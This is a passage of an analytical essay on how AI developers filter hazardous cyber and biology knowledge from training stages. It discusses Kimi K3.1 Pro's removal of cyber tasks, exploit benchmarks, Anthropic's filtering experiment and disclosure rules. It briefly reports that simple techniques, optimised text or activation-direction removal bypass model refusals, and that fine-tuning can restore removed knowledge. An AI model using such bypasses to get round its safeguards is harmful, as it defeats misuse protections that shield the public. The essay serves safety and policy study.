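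The ExploitGym gap is smaller than it looks, however. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's writing speed, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. Ignoring the time spent running programs, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, and K3 needed six hours to write roughly as many. With similar amounts of writing, GLM-5.3 scored 105 exploits and K3 scored 70, so GLM-5.3 leads by a factor of 1.5 instead of nearly 3. ExploitBench limits the number of steps instead of the time, so this adjustment doesn't explain the gap there.

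K3's weakness may come from how Moonshot trained it, though this has not been established. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the result to US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model, meaning it trained on that model's answers. If the model had refused to write exploits, its answers would teach a lot of programming but few exploits.

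XekRung shows that security training can improve a model's cyber scores without improving its general scores. Alibaba's researchers trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 5 billion more tokens of security data, then applied fine-tuning and RL. Its average over 15 cyber security tests rose from 72.0% to 81.0%, while its average on general tests fell from 73.3% to 72.5%. But most of the final cyber score was there before this training, and the tests lean towards knowledge, such as threat reports and professional certificates, so they may not reflect the ability to carry out an attack.

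These results suggest that general coding skill provides most of the ability a model needs to find flaws, while turning a flaw into a working exploit depends more on practice at that task. Even models with widely different ExploitBench scores have similar CyberGym scores.

K3.1 Pro doesn't fit this reading very well. Moonshot removed the cyber tasks it had identified, yet the model's score on exploits still rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. Maier reports that its score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 over the same period, so better programming, as measured by that test, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps long RL runs taught the model persistence and careful use of tools, which matter more for exploits than for ordinary coding. The removal may also have missed a lot of cyber material. Counting the security tasks left in the RL mix would help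 decide between these two explanations, but only Moonshot can do that.

### K3.1 Pro after release

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, under a licence that lets people modify and fine-tune the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. No outside group appears to have published a test of its hacking skill since then, but the safety research organisation FAR.AI did test its refusals. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple technique. Refusals therefore add little protection, and any lasting limit on misuse has to come from what the model can't do.

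The Indian Express reports that Moonshot says it aims to avoid extending the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability with open weights. The company says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is credible because closed models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network with no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

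Companies can monitor the use of closed models and cut off customers, so other open-weight models are a better comparison for judging the risk of misuse. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored just above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash before the cyber tasks were removed and just below it afterward. If the test has 21 tasks, each gap is one task. The removal may have kept Moonshot from releasing the best open-weight model for building exploits, though the model it released is not far behind.

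One argument for leaving the skill in is that it helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old code that rarely gets a security review. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates as critical or high. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped US models from helping.

Anyone with the K3.1 Pro weights can also try to reverse the removal. Fine-tuning a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters is expensive, but the training material is not hard to find, since Moonshot came across it in ordinary training data. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score through post-training alone, on a base model about a quarter the size of K3.1 Pro.

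## Which training stages developers say they filter

Moonshot removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's mid-training and RL data, but apparently not from its pretraining data. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data but described no such filter for later stages. Outsiders can learn which stages other developers filter only from what those developers publish, mostly model cards and the training-data summaries that EU law now requires.

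The newest of these documents are vague. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text data for the company's flagship model as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", without naming a hazard or a training stage. Thinking Machines, an American company, released the 975-billion-parameter open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says data processing "may include" filtering "to advance safety or other objectives".

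The table compares these with documents from earlier sections. "Unclear" means the developer mentions filtering for safety but not what it removes or when. The Moonshot row is based on press accounts of the company's announcement.

| Developer and document | Pretraining | Mid-training | Fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss model card (August 2025) | Hazard filter stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
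| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra summary (September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, experiment only (August 2025) | Hazard filter stated | Outside the experiment | Outside the experiment | Outside the experiment |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling model card (July 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro announcement (2026) | Not stated | Hazard filter stated | Not stated | Hazard filter stated |
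| Ai2, Olmo 3 paper (2025) | Other filter only | Other filter only | Other filter only | Other filter only |

None of these documents describes a hazard filter at every stage. A developer may still have filtered a stage listed as "not stated", since a company may routinely screen its RL problems without mentioning it. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies hide pretraining details because of competition and copyright risk. Both motives apply at least as strongly to later-stage data, which companies often pay experts to write.

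OpenAI's wording also changes from model to model. OpenAI described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" in the GPT-5 system card and used the same words for GPT-5.6. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only a general processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information. The EU summary, dated one day earlier, does mention safety, so the difference probably reflects drafting rather than a change of practice. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data, so OpenAI chooses pretraining text partly for safety.

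GPT-5.6 Sol retains a lot of expert biology knowledge, whatever OpenAI filters. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human expert on each of the organisation's four knowledge tests. It scored 68% on a test of niche facts that only a handful of specialists know. A broad biology filter would make such scores hard to achieve, but a narrow filter aimed at weapons might not affect them.

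### Anthropic's pretraining experiment

When O'Brien and colleagues released their models in August 2025, they noted that some developers reported filtering for safety but none described their methods. Anthropic published its own filtering experiment later that month, which is still the best-documented case from a commercial laboratory.

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models in each pair saw the same number of documents. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing about a third of the margin above chance. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction in that margin is probably between 22% and 44%.

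At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisier. When they made the filter too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

They compared six ways of finding hazardous text. The cheapest counted the names of dangerous things in a document. Another used an ordinary language model and one specialised in hazardous text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest on the test documents (0.96 on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms), followed by a small classifier trained on labelled examples (0.94). Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so they used the small classifier for the main filtering.

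Cost is less of an obstacle later in training, because fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Sonnet might also be more accurate there. It did poorly on real pretraining documents, but it did best on a language model's answers to exam questions, which is roughly what many fine-tuning sets contain. Nobody appears to have tested whether it is more accurate on fine-tuning data.

In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues filtered only pretraining data. They did not test any later stage, and they left for future work the question of how much of the reduction fine-tuning would reverse. Their unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a model that knows the subject well.

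Anthropic has since decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, publicly explained why in 2026. He wrote that removing only the most specific information had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. He said Anthropic had also tried filtering "this kind of data", but that it didn't provide enough assurance. His wording is ambiguous, but if he meant training records of tool use, this is the only public sign that Anthropic has filtered data from later training stages.

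Wei gave no scores. A contributor to Deep Ignorance asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or several steps, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Until Anthropic answers these questions, Wei's account is a good reason to doubt that narrow filtering is enough for a highly capable model, but it doesn't show how well a careful filter would work.

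### What 55 technical reports disclose

Documentation is also thin for a much less sensitive kind of filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) examined 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers remove "harmful" content from pretraining data, meaning content that may hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination, not weapons knowledge. Developers have little security reason to hide how they filter such content, so their documentation of filters for hazardous knowledge is unlikely to be better.

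The survey found eight filtering approaches, including word lists, blocked websites and toxicity classifiers. The reports for ten of the 37 models it classified mentioned no approach. This table shows the entries for large developers. All of these models have since been superseded, so the table is evidence of how companies document their filters, not of how they filter today.

| Developer | Model | Approach to harmful pretraining text |
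|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Claude | Not mentioned |
| Google | Gemini | Internal safety policy |
| Google | Gemma | Toxicity classifier and rules |
| Meta | Llama 3 | Internal safety policy |
| Microsoft | Phi-3.5 | Human involvement in building the dataset |
| xAI | Grok-2 | Not mentioned |
| Mistral | Mixtral | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Not mentioned |
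| Alibaba | Qwen | Toxicity classifier |

Even developers that report filtering often describe it in only a sentence or two. Google says little more about Gemma's filtering than that it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers" to remove harmful or low-quality content. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that an earlier generation of developers published their filters and results, but most developers no longer do.

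They also ran seven filters on samples of web text and measured the share of mentions of named people that each one removed. For Western men, the share ranged from 0.11% with one toxicity classifier to 44.6% with one quality filter. When a developer says only that it filtered its data, the amount removed could therefore vary by a factor of about 400. One word list also removed a larger share of mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%).

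### Why filtering is uneven

One possible reason is that later-stage data comes from many more suppliers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists private datasets from third parties, tasks written by vendors and experienced professionals, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT. It also used synthetic text from three of its earlier models and from unnamed third-party models. OpenAI collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, although its web crawl ended around May.

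Thinking Machines works with vendors and experts on specialty datasets, according to its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company also used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Vendors and outside models produce data without reference to the developer's hazard filter, so that data could easily include facts that the filter removed.

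But this explains an oversight better than a deliberate choice. The developer handles all stored data before training, and running an existing classifier over it takes very little compute. Having separate teams may make an oversight more likely, but this is mostly conjecture because developers publish so little about how they divide the work. Developers can keep tighter control. Microsoft AI, for example, processed every pretraining source in-house, used no text written by language models at that stage, and did not train on the outputs of other companies' models.

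Fear of losing scientific skill is a stronger reason, at least for broad filters. Wei wrote that making a model truly unhelpful with chemical and biological weapons would probably require removing a very wide range of chemistry and biology. He wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to beneficial research.

Published evidence suggests that narrow filters do little harm to general abilities. Neither Chen and colleagues' filter nor the weaker Deep Ignorance filter lowered general test scores much. More precise methods, such as filtering individual tokens, may help further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests this method, also using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much compute to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The effect grew with model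 size, which is encouraging for larger models. However, Glarou and Jaggi found that token filtering also made their models noticeably worse at predicting answers in the neighbouring field of biology.

These measurements cover pretraining and mid-training. No one seems to have published a measurement of what a developer would lose by dropping hazardous science problems from RL. The loss may be small for a general model, since biology made up only 1.9% of Microsoft AI's science and mathematics problems.

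The value of coding is the best explanation for the lack of cyber filters, though it can't explain the lack of biology filters. Coding is among the most profitable uses of these models, and a model that repairs software needs much of the same knowledge as one that attacks it. GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber skill in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's overview of its safety measures lists strict isolation, monitoring of the model's actions and training against attempts to bypass its safeguards, but no removal of cyber data. Moonshot removed cyber tasks and kept general coding, which shows that a commercial developer will sometimes filter cyber data even though doing so may reduce coding skill.

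Some developers may also believe that refusals are enough. For closed models, they usually rely on more, because they can screen every prompt and answer with separate classifiers and suspend users. Wei prefers this approach partly because a developer can update a classifier when a new attack appears, whereas changing a pretraining filter means retraining the model. This is a good argument for closed models, but it fails for open-weight ones because users can run them without the classifier.

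In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines accepts that refusals offer open-weight models little protection. It cites research showing that attackers can bypass refusals with optimised text or remove them by changing a single direction in the model's activations. The company is interested in filtering but calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution".

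The company instead based its decision to release Inkling on a comparison with existing open-weight models. It tested Inkling internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst the model could do. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those existing models pose.

This suggests another reason for uneven filtering, perhaps the most important one for open models. If several similar models already contain the knowledge, removing it from one more protects almost nobody, so each developer can reasonably skip the filter as long as the others do. The argument is much weaker for the most capable open model, because an attacker would have no equally good alternative and later developers would compare their own models with it. Thinking Machines itself says that staying behind the frontier of dangerous capability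 is "important but not sufficient".

### A general model and an expert model

A contributor to Deep Ignorance has proposed a way to reduce the harm to science from filtering. The developer would filter pretraining and mid-training data, then make two copies of the model. One copy would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. It would have knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate. The other would train further on the removed text and other sensitive material before its own post-training, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

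The two models would share the most expensive stage, so the extra cost would mostly be a second round of post-training and the additional training for the expert copy. That additional training could be long, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had still not caught up after 305 million tokens of biology papers, but a developer that kept everything it removed would have plenty of text for it. Roland and colleagues' removable modules are meant to achieve the same result without splitting the model.

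Under the plan, the developer would still need to filter the general model's fine-tuning sets and RL tasks. Synthetic data would be a weak point. OpenAI already uses its existing models to write training data for new ones. If the expert model, or an older model trained on unfiltered data, wrote science traces for the general model, it could pass on the facts that the developer had filtered out.

Branching also depends on checking users properly and preventing theft of the expert model. It may suit a company that wants to release open weights, since it could publish the general model and offer the expert one only through its own interface. Anyone could then fine-tune the published model, which is the problem that now worries O'Brien.

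### O'Brien's argument about open weights

O'Brien led the study that provides some of the best evidence for filtering, but in October 2026 he argued that filtering alone can't make an open-weight model safe, because attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing subject or put the relevant documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in context, for example by a search tool, but this weakness now worries him more.

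In 2025, O'Brien thought that a model gave little extra help to someone who already had the documents or a search tool, because that person could read them. He changed his mind because of agents that carry out long tasks. He can program, yet he finds that agents running his experiments around the clock help him enormously. Similarly, a filtered model might be very useful to an attacker who has the right papers but lacks the time or skill to use them.

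He now thinks his paper made filtering look too promising and should have put more weight on how it fails. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning an excluded subject later, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies the information. No such method is ready. In Deep Ignorance, circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied abstracts, but it no longer worked once the researchers fine-tuned the models.

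There is little evidence that any company treats filtering as a robust solution for language models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss after deliberately training it to be dangerous, and Thinking Machines calls filtering an open question. The evidence is stronger for biological models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

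Another critic argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the name of a stronger one, so the filter hardly matters. O'Brien offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, a capable model, as a counterexample. Headlines about it made the removal of cyber data sound more effective than Moonshot's own results did. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the critic expected them to be weaker than the model the company had demonstrated.

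An older objection to filtering, which Thinking Machines also raises, is that a capable model could work out the missing facts from general science. This is more plausible for software flaws than for laboratory facts. The Deep Ignorance models were too weak to show what a much stronger model could reconstruct.

Others have argued that a developer able to stop a model from misusing what it finds online wouldn't need to filter the training data. That may be true of a closed model with good monitoring, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private computer, so removing knowledge from such a model still has some value.

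O'Brien's main claim seems right, but a safeguard that attackers can defeat may still be worth having if defeating it takes effort. To restore filtered knowledge, an attacker has to collect suitable text and pay for training. If the developer's mid-training mix has already restored it, the attacker can skip both steps.

### What disclosure rules require

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The form covers the approximate amount of each type of data, its sources, how the developer respects copyright reservations, and how the developer removes illegal content. The forms completed by OpenAI and Thinking Machines reveal little about hazard filters.

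There is no field for hazardous knowledge. The question about illegal content doesn't cover it, because most of the relevant text, including the biology papers behind WMDP, is legal to publish. OpenAI answers that question by saying its methods "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, and Thinking Machines says it "performs some filtering".

The form covers synthetic text, user conversations and material from vendors, so it includes later-stage data. But it doesn't separate the stages, so a reader can't tell whether synthetic tokens entered training before or after a filter. The largest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a reader also can't tell whether a developer used a billion synthetic tokens or several trillion.

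OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Thinking Machines has not. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists training-data filtering as one example of a safeguard and lets developers choose suitable measures. A signatory could probably rely on classifiers and access controls instead.

China's standard GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data. The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than mandatory. Its title doesn't mention mid-training or RL. Mid-training text could reasonably count as pretraining data, but an RL environment also contains tools and a scoring rule, which a standard written for datasets may not fit.

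The EU form has an optional field for other information about data processing. A developer could use it to state which training stages it filters for hazardous knowledge without revealing its keyword list or thresholds. OpenAI and Thinking Machines entered "N/A".
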